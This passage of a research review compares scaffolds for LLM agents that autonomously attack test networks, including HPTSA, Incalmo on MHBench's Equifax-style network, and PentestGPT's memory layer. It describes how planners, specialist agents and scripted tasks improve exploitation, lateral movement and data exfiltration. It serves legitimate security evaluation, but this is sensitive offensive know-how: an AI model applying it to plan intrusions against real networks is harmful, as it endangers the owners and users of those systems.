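The increase in accounts somewhat overstates the progress, because an attacker who controls a domain's main server can copy all of its users' credentials at once. Still, taking entire domains goes far beyond capturing one to three accounts, as each 2025 run did. The planner and executor were separate throughout, so better models are the most likely reason for most of the change, though Happe and Cito also changed parts of the scaffold.

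Happe and Cito did not test the 2026 version with its planner removed. The closest comparison is a few pilot runs with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent with no separate planner. It managed the first break-in on GOAD but didn't progress to attacks that needed several stages. This is consistent with a planner helping most on long attacks, but Happe and Cito caution that they observed only one model with one scaffold at one time. They also describe separating planning from execution as "not strictly mandatory" for successful attacks on this network, and expect tasks to need less scaffolding as models improve.

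Cochise's logs could help show what the planner contributes. They label each call to the model with its purpose, such as choosing a task or revising the plan, and record every command with its output. Researchers could use them to measure how often the executor fixes a failed command itself, how often the planner has to step in, and how much of the budget each kind of repair uses. Happe and Cito have released the logs but don't report these figures.

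## Do teams of specialist agents recover better than a single agent?

In a scaffold with one planner and one executor, the executor must handle every kind of weakness. Many researchers have instead built teams, in which each agent specialises in one kind of attack and a manager decides which agent works next. *xOffense* (2025), which introduces one such system, claims that teams with defined roles "consistently improve reliability". In later comparisons, however, some single agents do better than most teams, and part of the apparent benefit of teamwork comes from trying more than once.

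### How HPTSA sends its agents back

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes HPTSA, an early team of agents that attacks websites and is built on GPT-4 Turbo. Single agents that had started on one type of vulnerability found it hard to go back and try another, so HPTSA gives that job to a manager.

A planner first explores the site and decides which pages and types of attack look promising. It passes instructions to a manager, which chooses among six agents. Four each specialise in one type of web vulnerability, such as database injection. The fifth runs a vulnerability scanner, and the sixth is a generalist. Each agent has its own prompt and five or six documents.

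HPTSA is supposed to recover from a failed attempt through its manager. When an agent finishes, the manager reads what happened and can then send the same agent back with fuller instructions, or call a different one and pass on what the first agent learned.

One trace in the paper contains nine such runs against a single site. The manager first sent the agent for script injection. On its first run, this agent logged in and stopped with a list of ideas. On its second, it reached the administration page and exploited a flaw there, but not the one under test. On its third, it explored more menus and found the flaw under test. The database specialist then failed three times. The manager then told a third specialist to focus on the administration page, and that specialist succeeded on its first run.

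The narrower instructions for the third specialist suggest that the manager used information from the earlier runs, but it is less clear that failure triggered the reruns. The third specialist ran twice more after it succeeded, and failed both times. Every specialist in the trace ran exactly three times, so the trace would look much the same if HPTSA always ran each specialist three times, whatever the result.

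### What HPTSA gained, and from which part

The paper has two versions with different results. In both, the baseline is a single GPT-4 agent that also has no description of the vulnerability.

| Version | Vulnerabilities | Success in one attempt | Success within five attempts | Gain over a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 33.3% | 53% | 4.5 times (one attempt), 2.7 times (five) |
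| Later | 14 | 18% | 42% | 4.3 times (one attempt), 2.0 times (five) |

The gain is smaller over five attempts, perhaps because a single agent can make up part of the difference by starting again. By these ratios, the single agent exploited three vulnerabilities within five attempts in both versions, while the team exploited eight in the first version and six in the later version.

Fang and colleagues also tested the team with one generic agent in place of the specialists, and with specialists that had no documents. The table below turns the first version's ratios into approximate results. (It reads "27% lower" and "20% lower" as percentage points, because only that reading gives whole numbers of vulnerabilities.)

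| Set-up | Success in one attempt | Exploited within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 33% | 8 of 15 |
| Team with a generic agent | about 8% | 4 of 15 |
| Specialists without documents | about 8% | 5 of 15 |
| Single agent | about 7% | 3 of 15 |

The team with a generic agent apparently kept its planner and manager, so it could still go back and try again, but it did hardly better than a single agent. Most of the gain appeared only when the specialists had documents about their subject. Such documents, like the tool documentation Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT, probably help mainly by preventing mistakes.

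### Did the agents know the vulnerabilities in advance?

A zero-day vulnerability is one that a system's owner doesn't yet know about. Henke, who built AutoPentest, objects that the HPTSA agents' prompts included an official description of each vulnerability, which would make the "zero-day" claim questionable.

The paper doesn't support this claim. Fang and colleagues gave the descriptions to a separate comparison agent as an upper bound. In the paper's first version, that agent's success rate within five attempts was about 1.4 times HPTSA's.

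However, HPTSA got some help with individual targets. Fang and colleagues adapted the prompts to each vulnerability, for example by including a login for the site. They kept the prompts private at OpenAI's request, so outsiders can't check what else was in them. The vulnerabilities were also already public, though they came out between February and May 2024, after the model's training data ended.

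### Thirteen systems on one model

Peng and colleagues ran the widest comparison of teams and single agents. They tested 13 open-source systems and two baselines, all on DeepSeek-Chat v3.2 so that differences between models would not affect the ranking. They chose 22 of the 104 XBOW challenges (nine easy, nine medium and four hard), and each system attempted every challenge twice. Each success earned two, three or five points depending on difficulty, for a maximum score of 130.

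This main comparison produced 660 logs, and further experiments on tools, models and knowledge bases brought the total to more than 1,500. Over 15 researchers spent four months reading the logs.

| System | Design | Easy and medium (of 90) | Hard (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Team | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | Team | 68 | 15 | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | Single agent | 67 | 10 | 77 |
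| SickHackShark | Team | 67 | 10 | 77 |
| Tinyctfer | Single agent | 58 | 10 | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | Single agent | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| newmapta | Team | 54 | 0 | 54 |

The other six systems, all teams, scored between 18 and 48. All three single agents made the top six, though CyberStrikeAI did so by one point. The single agents averaged 67 and the ten teams averaged 51.

I would not conclude from this that adding agents makes a system worse. The two best systems are teams, and three single agents are a small sample. Two of those three are built on commercial coding agents, which may explain much of their strength, since plain coding agents with simple prompts scored 72 and 69 as baselines. The 13 systems also differ in tools, prompts and memory. The researchers used the same model for all of them, but most systems kept their own limits on how long to continue, so the amount of computation varied.

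"Single agent" is itself a judgement here. XBow-Competition and CyberStrikeAI both include additional agents, but the logs showed that neither system ever called them.

CTFSOLVER's first place is also weak evidence for teamwork. One agent explores the site and suggests several attacks. Identical agents then try them in parallel, each for at most 30 rounds, and all stop when one succeeds. Peng and colleagues consider this part of the design closer to several independent single agents than to a collaborating team. An agent that gets stuck doesn't have to recover if another is already trying a different attack.

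Teams do have an advantage in how much text the model must read at once, because they can split the task's history among their members. A single agent sends its growing history back to the model at every call, so on hard tasks it used more tokens per call than most teams did. But splitting the history doesn't always reduce total token use. On the easy and medium tasks, for which Peng and colleagues give detailed figures, the two leading teams made more calls and used roughly as many tokens overall as the single agents built on coding agents. CHYing and H-Pentest, two weaker teams, used few tokens partly because they forgot information they later needed.

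### How a failure reaches the planner

In the logs they read, Peng and colleagues found several ways that even a team with a planner can fail to learn from its failures.

In the system sub-agent-autopt, the executor reported too little after a failed task. The planner then often issued nearly the same task again, and the executor repeated its earlier work until the time or budget ran out. This system made far more model calls than the others and scored only 32.

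CHYing's planner usually offered two plans, each with a confidence rating. The main agent took the one with the higher rating, so in practice the team still followed a single path. In H-Pentest, by contrast, three supervisors advised one executor at the same time, and their advice sometimes conflicted.

In Cruiser, a separate agent reviewed progress and suggested the next four steps. The executor usually carried out only the first before the reviewer produced four more, and the context filled up with near-duplicate plans. VulnBot could revise its plan within a phase but couldn't return to an earlier one, so replanning during exploitation couldn't recover anything it had missed during reconnaissance.

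LuaN1aoAgent handled failure better. One of its agents works out why a task failed, and the system updates a shared graph of tasks and findings accordingly. The executor chooses its next task from that graph, so it can't simply ignore the feedback as it might ignore written advice. RefPentester, a system outside the 13, scores each result against fixed rules and extracts a reason only when a task has failed. It sends the reason to either the part that writes commands or the part that chooses the route, so in principle it can treat a wrong command differently from a wrong plan.

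A single agent avoids many of these problems because the error message goes straight into the context it uses to choose its next action, at least until that context grows too long.

### A task that needs two weaknesses

One medium challenge requires the attacker to combine two weaknesses, which makes it a better test of planning than most XBOW tasks. Peng and colleagues sorted the 30 runs, two for each of the 15 systems, by how far they got:

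| Furthest point reached | Runs |
|---|---|
| Did not find all the weaknesses | 10 |
| Found them but did not combine them | 11 |
| Tried to combine them and went wrong | 4 |
| Completed the chain | 5 |

Five of the 30 runs (16.7%) completed the chain, and the other 25 stalled. No system completed it more than once. The ten teams succeeded in 3 of their 20 runs. The three single agents and two baselines succeeded in 2 of their 10, and both successes came from baselines. There were too few runs to show that either design is better.

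The successful CTFSOLVER run shows how parallel agents can sometimes help each other. One agent had uploaded a file. Another, whose own attack was blocked, noticed the upload feature and used it to complete the attack chain. The second agent changed course after a failure, but Peng and colleagues consider this a lucky coincidence because nothing in the design makes it likely to happen again. They are more positive about LuaN1aoAgent and SickHackShark, which kept explicit records of the weaknesses they found. Even so, both systems failed once. LuaN1aoAgent had misidentified the site's programming language early on, and SickHackShark mistook the output of its own test for the flag.

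Changing the model made a larger difference. When Peng and colleagues replaced DeepSeek with Claude Opus 4.6 in the three single-agent systems, all three completed the chain reliably.

### Teamwork or extra attempts?

A team usually does more work than a single agent, so comparing them fairly is difficult. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) cites Anthropic's estimate that its multi-agent system uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a similar single agent. A single agent could make more than three attempts with that many tokens. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) therefore separates success in one complete pass from the combined successes of several passes. This distinction is easy to miss when one "attempt" by a team includes attempts by several agents.

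*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing five layouts on 20 small targets, each with one vulnerability. Every layout ran with three models, with and without access to the source code, for 600 runs in total. The prompts, tools and budget limit stayed the same.

The layouts also differed in how many suspected vulnerabilities they could test before giving up:

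| Layout | Suspicions it could test | Confirmed the vulnerability | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner with a specialist | One | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| Three agents that vote | Two | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| Single agent | Its whole list | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Planner branch and second branch | Two | 51.7% | $0.155 |
| Three agents that don't communicate | Three whole lists | 64.2% | $0.143 |

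The central planner also made a list, but it passed only the first suspicion to the specialist. If that one was wrong, the run failed. The single agent worked down its own list until something succeeded, and did 14 percentage points better. I think the team did worse largely because it lacked this simple form of recovery. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how a manager like HPTSA's, which can send agents back, would have done.

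In the best layout, three agents worked separately and the software kept the best result. This layout succeeded 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a single agent. If the agents' chances of success had been independent, the three would have reached about 88%, but they probably often failed on the same targets. The extra agents added 20 percentage points when they couldn't see the source code and 6.7 when they could. Judging by the cost per success, a run with three agents cost about three times as much as a run with one.

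An experiment in defence comes closer to separating the effects of specialist knowledge and recovery. In *COHORT* (2026), agents propose changes meant to stop an attack on a test network. A single agent's proposals worked 10.7% of the time. A team of specialists raised this to 38.6%, and adding a critic that sent proposals back for revision raised it to 46.7%. The specialists account for about three quarters of the total gain, and the critic, whose role is to correct mistakes, accounts for the rest.

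With up to ten attempts, however, the single agent found at least one working change in 78% of runs, compared with 98% for the full team. The team cost $0.47 per proposal and the single agent $0.09, which works out to about $1.01 and $0.84 per working change. The team was therefore more reliable but not better value. The result may not carry over from defence to attack.

### Scaffolds that share their findings

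The best evidence that communication itself might help comes from *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026). The experiment tested four scaffolds with the same model on 33 challenges from Cybench, a collection of hacking-competition tasks. Two of the scaffolds wrap the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The other two are CAI, a security framework with a small set of tools, and GCAI, a short program derived from CAI.

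Seven of the paper's eight authors work at Alias Robotics, which develops both CAI and alias2-mini, the model used in the experiment. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that combining scaffolds improves a mid-range model's performance.

First, each scaffold worked alone. Then all four worked in parallel on separate copies of each challenge, and all stopped when one found the flag. In a third set-up, they also shared a file, which the software periodically reminded some of them to read or add to.

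| Set-up | Solved (of 33) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Codex scaffold alone | 15 | $1,713 |
| Claude Code scaffold alone | 15 | $5,122 |
| Four separate runs, combined | 17 | $8,841 |
| Four in parallel, no sharing | 17 | $7,322 |
| Four in parallel, shared file | 19 | $5,480 |

The last two rows are the useful ones to compare because both use the same four scaffolds and time limits. With sharing, the scaffolds solved two more challenges and cost 25% less, so greater spending doesn't explain the gain.

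The details make it doubtful that sharing does either. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues name five challenges that the scaffolds solved with the shared file but not in the parallel runs without it. CAI solved three of these, but it never read or wrote to the shared file and received no reminders, so its extra successes must have come from ordinary variation between attempts. The Claude Code scaffold had already solved one of those three when it worked alone. At most two of the five could be due to shared findings, one solved by the Codex scaffold after 43 minutes and one by the Claude Code scaffold after 51. Another scaffold's note may have got them out of a dead end, or they may have just needed the time.

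Chance could easily produce a difference of two, because each scaffold ran only once per challenge in each set-up. At least one challenge was solved only in the separate runs and at least one only in the parallel runs without sharing, although the scaffolds exchanged no information in either case.

The paper's numbers also conflict. Gaining five challenges and losing one would raise the total from 17 to 21, but the paper reports 19. An appendix table lists 19 solved challenges for CAI alone and 29 for the four scaffolds together, while the paper elsewhere gives 7 and 17.

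The comparison between the team and a single scaffold is less fair than it looks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the shared set-up as similar in cost to the Claude Code scaffold, which solved 15 challenges, but the Codex scaffold also solved 15 for about a third of the money. Three Codex runs would cost about $5,139, slightly less than one run of the team. They didn't test this, but alias2-mini solved 16 in an earlier test with three attempts per challenge, under different limits on time and cost. That is one fewer than the four scaffolds solved without sharing, so repeated attempts might provide most of the benefit of using different scaffolds.

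These experiments mostly involve a single website, service or puzzle, where there is little work to divide. A large network could give a team more to do. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried a single attacker, several attackers with isolated contexts, and a team that could communicate. They chose the communicating team for their tests on professional training networks because it could coordinate an attack across network segments.

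## What changes when the model plans in high-level actions?

In a team of specialist agents, models still write the commands, and any model can get one wrong. Incalmo mostly uses ordinary code to write them instead. A language model plans the attack by choosing among five kinds of task, and a separate program for each kind, called a task agent, works out the commands. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* and in the later version of that paper, *Incalmo*.

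Planning in high-level actions changed results more than any of the scaffolds in the earlier sections. Most of the gain seems to come from the model making fewer mistakes and fewer decisions, although it sometimes recovers from a bad choice.

### Five tasks and the code behind them

The five tasks follow MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that attackers use.

| Task | What the model chooses | What the task agent works out |
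|---|---|---|
| Scan | Which networks to scan, and from which machine | Tool settings, and how to read the output |
| Move laterally | A target, and a machine to attack it from | Which known weakness or stolen login gives access |
| Escalate privileges | A captured machine | Which known weakness gives more rights on it |
| Find information | A captured machine | Where to look for logins and valuable files |
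| Exfiltrate data | The machine that holds the data | A route for copying the data out of the network |

These tasks are broad. Moving laterally, for example, includes both breaking into a web server through a software flaw and logging in to a database with a stolen password, and the model doesn't need to determine which will work.

The model writes each decision as a short Python function, which can combine several tasks, such as repeating one attack on every database in a list. Incalmo runs the function, adds the results to the prompt and requests the next one, until the model signals that it has finished or time runs out. If the Python contains a mistake, the model gets the error message and can try again. The model can still make execution errors, but they occur in Python, whose error messages usually identify the real problem and are more helpful than those of many security tools.

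The environment-state service, one of three that support the planner and the task agents, is a database of what the agent has learned and captured. Small programs read the output of each command and update the database, so a password found at step 4 is still easy to find at step 40. The planner can query the database, for example to list the machines the agent hasn't yet captured.

The attack-graph service searches that database for ways to reach a given machine. Incalmo's version works with whatever the agent has discovered so far, while most older tools of this kind rely on a human expert's full description of the network. Incalmo tries every combination, which is fast enough for networks of a few hundred machines.

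The host-control service keeps a steady connection to each captured machine, so the agent doesn't have to rerun an exploit for every command.

All this takes about 8,000 lines of Python, compared with 630 for the 2026 version of Cochise. That code contains much of the knowledge about attacking a network that a model would otherwise need. The typed tools in PentestGPT v2 are a milder form of the same idea.

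### A dead end on the Equifax network

The largest test network is modelled on Equifax. It has two web servers with the same flaw as Equifax's real ones, and 48 databases on a separate network. One of the web servers, chosen at random, holds a file with logins for all the databases.

In the example run in *Incalmo*, Claude Sonnet 4 is the planner. It first captures one web server and looks for a way onward, but finds nothing useful. It then captures and searches the other web server, where it finds the logins it uses to capture the databases one after another. It copies out their data through a web server because the databases have no direct route to the attacker.

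This is recovery at the level of the plan. No tool failed and no error message appeared, so the planner had to judge that continuing with the first server would not help.

The recovery was fairly easy, though, because the network had only one other web server, the planner already knew about it, and attacking it took one more high-level action. With a shell, the model would have had to carry out the whole exploit again and could have made a mistake at any point.

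The first choice was also hardly a mistake. An attacker can't tell from outside which server holds the file, so even a perfect one would start with the wrong server half the time. In an example run from the earlier version of the paper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 found the logins on the first server it captured and never needed to change course. Both runs count equally as successes, although only Sonnet 4's involved any recovery.

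Anthropic, which took part in the research, compared runs on this network phase by phase. With only a shell, Sonnet 3.5 never scanned the target network. It searched the attacking machine for passwords, concluded that its environment was too restricted, and stopped. With Incalmo, the same model found both web servers within seconds.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Sonnet 3.5 could already reason about strategy but lacked the technical knowledge to act on it. That may be partly right, but the five tasks also supply some of the strategy. An agent that has captured nothing can do little except scan, and Incalmo has no task that would let it search its own machine pointlessly. Anthropic also points out that the model didn't have to recognise the web server's flaw, because the code identified and exploited it. Sonnet 3.5 assumed that the server was vulnerable without using the attack-graph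 service to check.

### Fewer decisions

Singer and colleagues count 246 steps in taking all the data from the Equifax network. If a model had to carry out each step itself, with a 1% chance of getting it wrong and not repairing the error, it would take all the data only about 8% of the time. If it had to make only ten decisions, with the same 1% error rate, and code carried them out without ever failing, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

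The real difference is probably smaller, because most of the 246 steps repeat the same few actions on 48 databases. A model that can perform them on one database using a shell can probably write a loop for the other 47. But the gain from fewer decisions alone could still be large.

The planner also writes little, which suggests that it makes few decisions. Sonnet 4 wrote an average of about 7,200 tokens per attack, perhaps ten pages, and read about 269,000.

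### Results on 40 networks

Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each, to test such attacks. They designed ten by hand, including the Equifax network, one inspired by the 2021 attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, and several common office layouts. In each network, the agent has to copy critical files or gain control of critical machines.

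A program generated the other 30. For each, it created two to four subnetworks of 7 to 15 hosts and placed a goal on 30% of the hosts outside the externally reachable subnetwork. It then added a random weakness, such as a flawed service or a login stored in plain text, to each link on the way to a goal. Another program checked that every goal was reachable.

Each system had five trials per network. With Sonnet 4, Incalmo reached at least one critical asset in 37 of the 40 networks, while the best shell-based baseline did so in 3. That baseline often worked on irrelevant tasks.

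Repeated attempts can't explain much of this gap. Incalmo succeeded in all five trials in 28 networks. Even if it succeeded only once in each of the other nine, its total would be 149 of 200 trials, or about 75%. The baseline succeeded in at most 15 of its 200 trials, or 7.5%.

However, Incalmo took every asset in only 9 of the 40 networks. The figure of 37 is more useful to a tester who wants to know whether an attacker could get in at all, but a tester who needs to find every exposed machine would often get an incomplete answer.

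The earlier version of the paper tested more models on the ten hand-built networks. Small models with Incalmo (Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2 Flash) took every asset in five of the networks. Larger models with a shell (Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) took every asset in none of them.

The clearest example is the chain of 25 machines linked by stored logins. Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo copied all 25 critical files, while the larger Sonnet 3.5 with a shell copied one. Sonnet 3.7 with a shell later copied 11, so a better model also helped, but less than Incalmo did.

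Singer and colleagues conclude that a good abstraction matters more than model size. This holds for the models they compared, but it isn't a fixed rule. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 later completed an attack on the Equifax network in two of five trials using only standard tools.

Small models can probably do well with Incalmo because the planning that remains is fairly simple. On many of these networks, an attacker could make a lot of progress just by searching every captured machine and trying every login it finds.

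### Taking Incalmo apart

Singer and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system to find out which ones matter.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| 19 low-level actions instead of the five tasks | No success in any of 10 networks, with any of six models |
| Five tasks, but the planner can't query the services | Success in one to five fewer networks, depending on the model |
| Model-based executors for all five tasks | Success in 0 of 3 networks |
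| A model-based executor for a single task | Success was still possible |

The two ablations at the top used models from 2024, such as Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o, so current models might do better in both.

#### Low-level actions instead of tasks

The 19 low-level actions were ready-made operations, such as reading a file or using a particular exploit. They correspond to the operations Incalmo combines to build its five tasks. The model could still query the environment-state and attack-graph services, but it had to choose and order the operations itself.

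Ready-made actions remove most syntax errors, yet no model reached even part of a goal. This is surprising if broken command syntax is the main problem. Preventing syntax errors clearly wasn't enough, although this version didn't rule out all execution errors, because the model could still pass the wrong input to an action.

The five tasks also put the operations in a workable order and match each exploit to the right weakness, so the model makes fewer choices and has fewer chances to lose track of what it was doing.

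High-level actions may also include scripted fallback. When the model selects a move to another machine, the task agent looks up the possible ways in. If one fails and the code succeeds with another, the planner receives only the report that the move succeeded. The success rates don't show how often this happens.

Two things weaken the comparison. First, a model limited to 19 fixed actions can't improvise anything its designers left out, as it could with a shell. Sonnet 3.5 did slightly better with a shell, which got it that one file from the chain of 25 machines. Second, the older models with a shell succeeded in almost none of the networks, so the low-level actions could have prevented many errors without producing a single success, because an agent that completes eight steps of a nine-step attack scores the same as one that never starts.

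#### No access to the services

In this version, the planner could choose among all five tasks but couldn't query the database or ask for possible attack routes. Models still succeeded on some networks, so these two services help but the tasks matter more.

Access to the services could help a planner avoid errors or recover from them. If it can look up which machines it controls, it is less likely to attack one of them again by mistake, and after hitting a dead end it can look for machines it hasn't tried. Singer and colleagues removed both services together, so their result doesn't distinguish the effect of better memory from that of better suggestions about where to go next.

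It also understates what the services do for the whole system, because only the planner lost access to them. The task agents still used them internally, for instance to find a route for stolen data.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The paper gives a range of one to five networks, but it also reports that GPT-4o mini went from partial success in two networks to partial success in all ten, a gain of eight. The same version lists one network in which no model achieved even partial success, so "all" is probably a mistake.

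#### Models instead of code

In Incalmo, model-based agents can replace the ordinary code that carries out the planner's high-level tasks. Each agent gets a task and has ten interactions to carry it out with commands. The system succeeded in none of three networks when models handled all five tasks, but the attack could still work when a model handled just one and code handled the rest.

This version has the same five tasks and the same division between planning and execution, so the planner has just as few decisions to make. A short list of sensible tasks is therefore not enough if the agents carrying them out are unreliable.

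Replacing a single agent with a model lowers the success rate much less than replacing all of them, because the attack needs every task to succeed. Suppose an attack needs four tasks and a model completes each one 60% of the time. With models for all four, the attack succeeds about 13% of the time. With one model and three faultless programs, it succeeds 60% of the time. The results fit this pattern, but three networks are too few to estimate the real rates.

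Unlike a program with no built-in alternatives, a model can read an error message and try a different command, so this version should have given the model more opportunities to recover from errors. In these tests, that flexibility didn't make up for this version's lower reliability.

The limit of ten interactions may be partly to blame, because a task such as moving to another machine can involve finding a weakness, preparing an exploit and correcting it several times. Cochise's 2025 executor repaired many of its own commands within the same limit, but its tasks were narrower. Testing a higher limit would help show whether Incalmo's model-based agents needed more interactions or were stuck.

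Together with the result for the 19 low-level actions, this suggests that Incalmo needs both high-level tasks and tested code to carry them out. Models failed when they had to combine ready-made actions themselves or carry out all the high-level tasks. The best results came when tested code did nearly everything between one strategic decision and the next, which leaves the model with less to get wrong and less to repair.

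### What the planner still gets wrong

In three of the 40 networks, Sonnet 4 with Incalmo didn't reach any critical assets. The planner didn't scan again after it gained access to a new part of the network, where it could have found services that were invisible from outside.

This is the loop from attack back to discovery that NIST described in 2008. The planner could have run Incalmo's scan task from any captured machine with one line of Python, but it didn't, so having reliable commands didn't help.

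For example, one of the hand-built office networks has 40 hosts, and its vulnerable management server shows up only in a scan from inside the network. In the earlier tests, the best models never ran that scan and spent their time on other possible targets.

The attack-graph service offered little help because it can only search what is already in the database. It also lacks a detailed model of firewalls, which Singer and colleagues suggest adding. A firewall may let outsiders reach only a server's website, while machines on the same subnetwork can also reach its other services. The attack-graph service doesn't represent that difference, so it can miss the reason to move to a neighbouring machine and look again.

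A more common problem is that the planner stops too early. Models often ended the run after reaching one goal, although in many of these runs the attack-graph service could have shown them further routes. This probably helps explain why Incalmo reached at least one asset in 37 networks but took every asset in only nine. Singer and colleagues suspect that models were trained on too few attack graphs to use the service well, and propose fine-tuning.

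Ordinary code might fix some of this more easily. Incalmo could keep a run going while its database still lists an untried route, or scan automatically from every newly captured machine. Either rule could raise the success rate without making the model better at detecting what it missed.

### Known weaknesses and no defenders

Incalmo's results depend on how well its code fits the test networks. The agents for moving laterally and escalating privileges use a small library that matches known vulnerabilities to working exploits. If a vulnerability isn't in the library, the attack can fail even when the planner chooses the right target and task. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the tools were built with these test scenarios in mind, and that attacks on real networks would need new tools.

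The 30 generated networks only partly address this. They put the weaknesses in new arrangements, which is a fair test of the planner. But the weaknesses are the same kinds as in the hand-built networks, so they barely test what happens when the library has no suitable exploit. That is also when an agent would most need to recover without the help of prewritten code. The hand-built networks have no Windows machines either, so the results don't show how Incalmo would do on a network like GOAD.

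The networks in these tests had no defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues later added AI defenders to two MHBench scenarios, one with 6 hosts and one with 30. Their attacker, which used tools directly rather than through Incalmo, had captured every flag in both scenarios without defenders, but it captured none against the most effective arrangement of defenders.

The defenders had a considerable advantage because they had privileged access to the machines they protected. Even so, these experiments show why recovery may be harder outside a static test. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender, the first round of security fixes took 4 to 15 minutes. On the undefended Equifax network, the vulnerable web server would stay vulnerable however long Sonnet 4 searched the wrong one. A defender could have fixed it by the time the planner stopped searching the wrong server.

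## Does a persistent record of the attack help?

Incalmo keeps a database of what the agent has found, but Singer and colleagues couldn't separate its value from that of the suggested attack routes in their ablation. Other researchers tested records more directly and found that a short log of failed commands helped an older model considerably. But adding more memory to an agent that already had a database made no measurable difference, and agents with good records still got stuck.

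### Storing, retrieving and acting

A record could help an agent recover after one approach fails. A password recorded early in the attack may open another machine dozens of steps later. A list of failed attempts can also keep the agent from repeating them.

A persistent record helps only if the agent stores a fact, sees it again when it matters, and acts on it. An agent that is guessing a password it found earlier may never have saved it, may have saved it somewhere the agent no longer reads, or may have it in the context window and ignore it. A bigger database only helps with the first problem.

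The simplest kind of record is a summary in the context window. When the history gets long, the software replaces the older part with a condensed version. The model always sees the summary, but the summary may leave out a detail it needs later. Peng and colleagues cite a test of the hacking-competition agent EnIGMA in which an overly simple summariser lowered the success rate by 2.6%.

A structured database sits outside the context window and can hold everything, but code or a model has to decide which entries to show the model running the attack. *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Intentest, a system that stores verified facts in a graph and accepts a new task only if it builds on facts already there. If a task is still unfinished after 180 seconds, the software gives the model another 90 seconds to stop probing and write down what the partial output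 shows.

The model can also keep its own notes, using one tool to write them and another to read them. It then has to decide when to use each tool, and it may fail to use either.

### The autonomous PentestGPT

Lovelace and colleagues tested extra memory on a version of PentestGPT that has little in common with the original three-module design. The 2026 version has two model roles, a Supervisor and an Executor, with ordinary code between them.

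The Supervisor reads a selection of what the run has found and picks one task, or proposes that the job is done. The code, called the controller, checks that choice and passes the task to the Executor, which runs the tools. The controller then checks the result and saves it in a database. The Supervisor and Executor models both start a new session every time, so the next decision can use only what the controller selects from the database or what the model looks up.

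An observation used as evidence has to be an exact, unbroken excerpt from real output. This should keep invented findings out of the record, but the model could still misinterpret the excerpt.

Each task has one of six types: discover, enumerate, test, exploit, verify or recover. The Supervisor can therefore choose recovery as a separate task, though Lovelace and colleagues don't report how often it did.

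The controller also distinguishes between kinds of failure. According to the PentestGPT project's documentation, a command that ran and returned an error can serve as evidence that something doesn't work, but a broken connection to the tool cannot. The controller automatically retries a failed task only if the Executor had not yet acted. This is more careful than the old task tree, which used "failed" for every kind of failure. However, a mistyped command can also return an error, which might then count as evidence against a good route.

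The Supervisor receives only a small part of the database: the open tasks and their dependencies, the last four closed tasks, about six recent observations, and a condensed history. According to the project's documentation, this is the main performance problem, because older results drop out of view and the agent repeats earlier exploration. But when the project's developers examined a failed run on Enigma, a HackTheBox machine, they blamed planning instead, because the Supervisor had kept dividing its exploration into smaller tasks and never chose to exploit anything.

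If the first explanation is right, giving the Supervisor access to older findings should help.

### A memory layer with nothing to fix

Lovelace and colleagues added such access through code that copies every new observation into text files, which the Supervisor can consult before it proposes more exploration. They tested the system with and without this memory layer on three practice machines, using Claude Opus 4.8.

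| Machine | Memory layer | Solved | Average decisions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Off | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | $0.82 |
| Metasploitable 2 | On | 2 of 2 | 3.0 | $0.79 |
| Bob | Off | 3 of 3 | 9.3 | $5.99 |
| Bob | On | 3 of 3 | 9.0 | $5.98 |
| Tr0ll | Off | 3 of 3 | 9.0 | $3.60 |
| Tr0ll | On | 3 of 3 | 6.3 | $3.04 |

All 17 trials succeeded, so the layer had no room to improve the success rate. (Lovelace and colleagues excluded runs that ended because of a crash, a refusal by the model's provider, or a budget that ran out while the agent was still making progress. They don't give the number of exclusions.)

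The Supervisor did use the layer, reading at least one page in 16 of its 27 decisions on Bob. The layer was meant to stop the Supervisor from repeating discovery tasks with the same objective, but no such repeat occurred in any trial, with or without the layer.

The 30% drop in decisions on Tr0ll could easily be chance. There was no repeated work for the layer to prevent, and each condition had only three trials. Runs within a condition could also vary widely, with the Bob runs without the layer costing between $1.84 and $10.28.

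Extra memory also adds work. On Metasploitable 2, the Supervisor wrote about 18% more per decision with the layer on. In an early version, the Executor could also consult the files. In one task, it spent so many turns looking things up that it stopped one step short of full control of the machine. Lovelace and colleagues then restricted the files to the Supervisor.

A similar idea was tested in the original three-module PentestGPT, running Kimi K2.5. After each cycle, the model made an extra call to record confirmed findings and dead ends, and the software put those notes in front of the next tool output. On Metasploitable 2, with five trials in each condition, the average number of cycles was 2.4 both with and without notes. With notes, the average reasoning time per cycle rose from 99 to 287 seconds.

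An agent that finishes in two or three cycles has little to forget, so notes are unlikely to help it much. They had a better chance of helping on Bob and Tr0ll, where the older system stalled, but Lovelace and colleagues moved on to the autonomous version before testing notes on either.

The researchers draw no statistical conclusions because no condition had more than five trials. They acknowledge that solutions to the practice machines are public and that the models may have seen them in training. They also say they can't tell from their autonomous trials whether the layer would help in a longer attack, where early findings do leave the Supervisor's view.

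### Evidence in view, no change of plan

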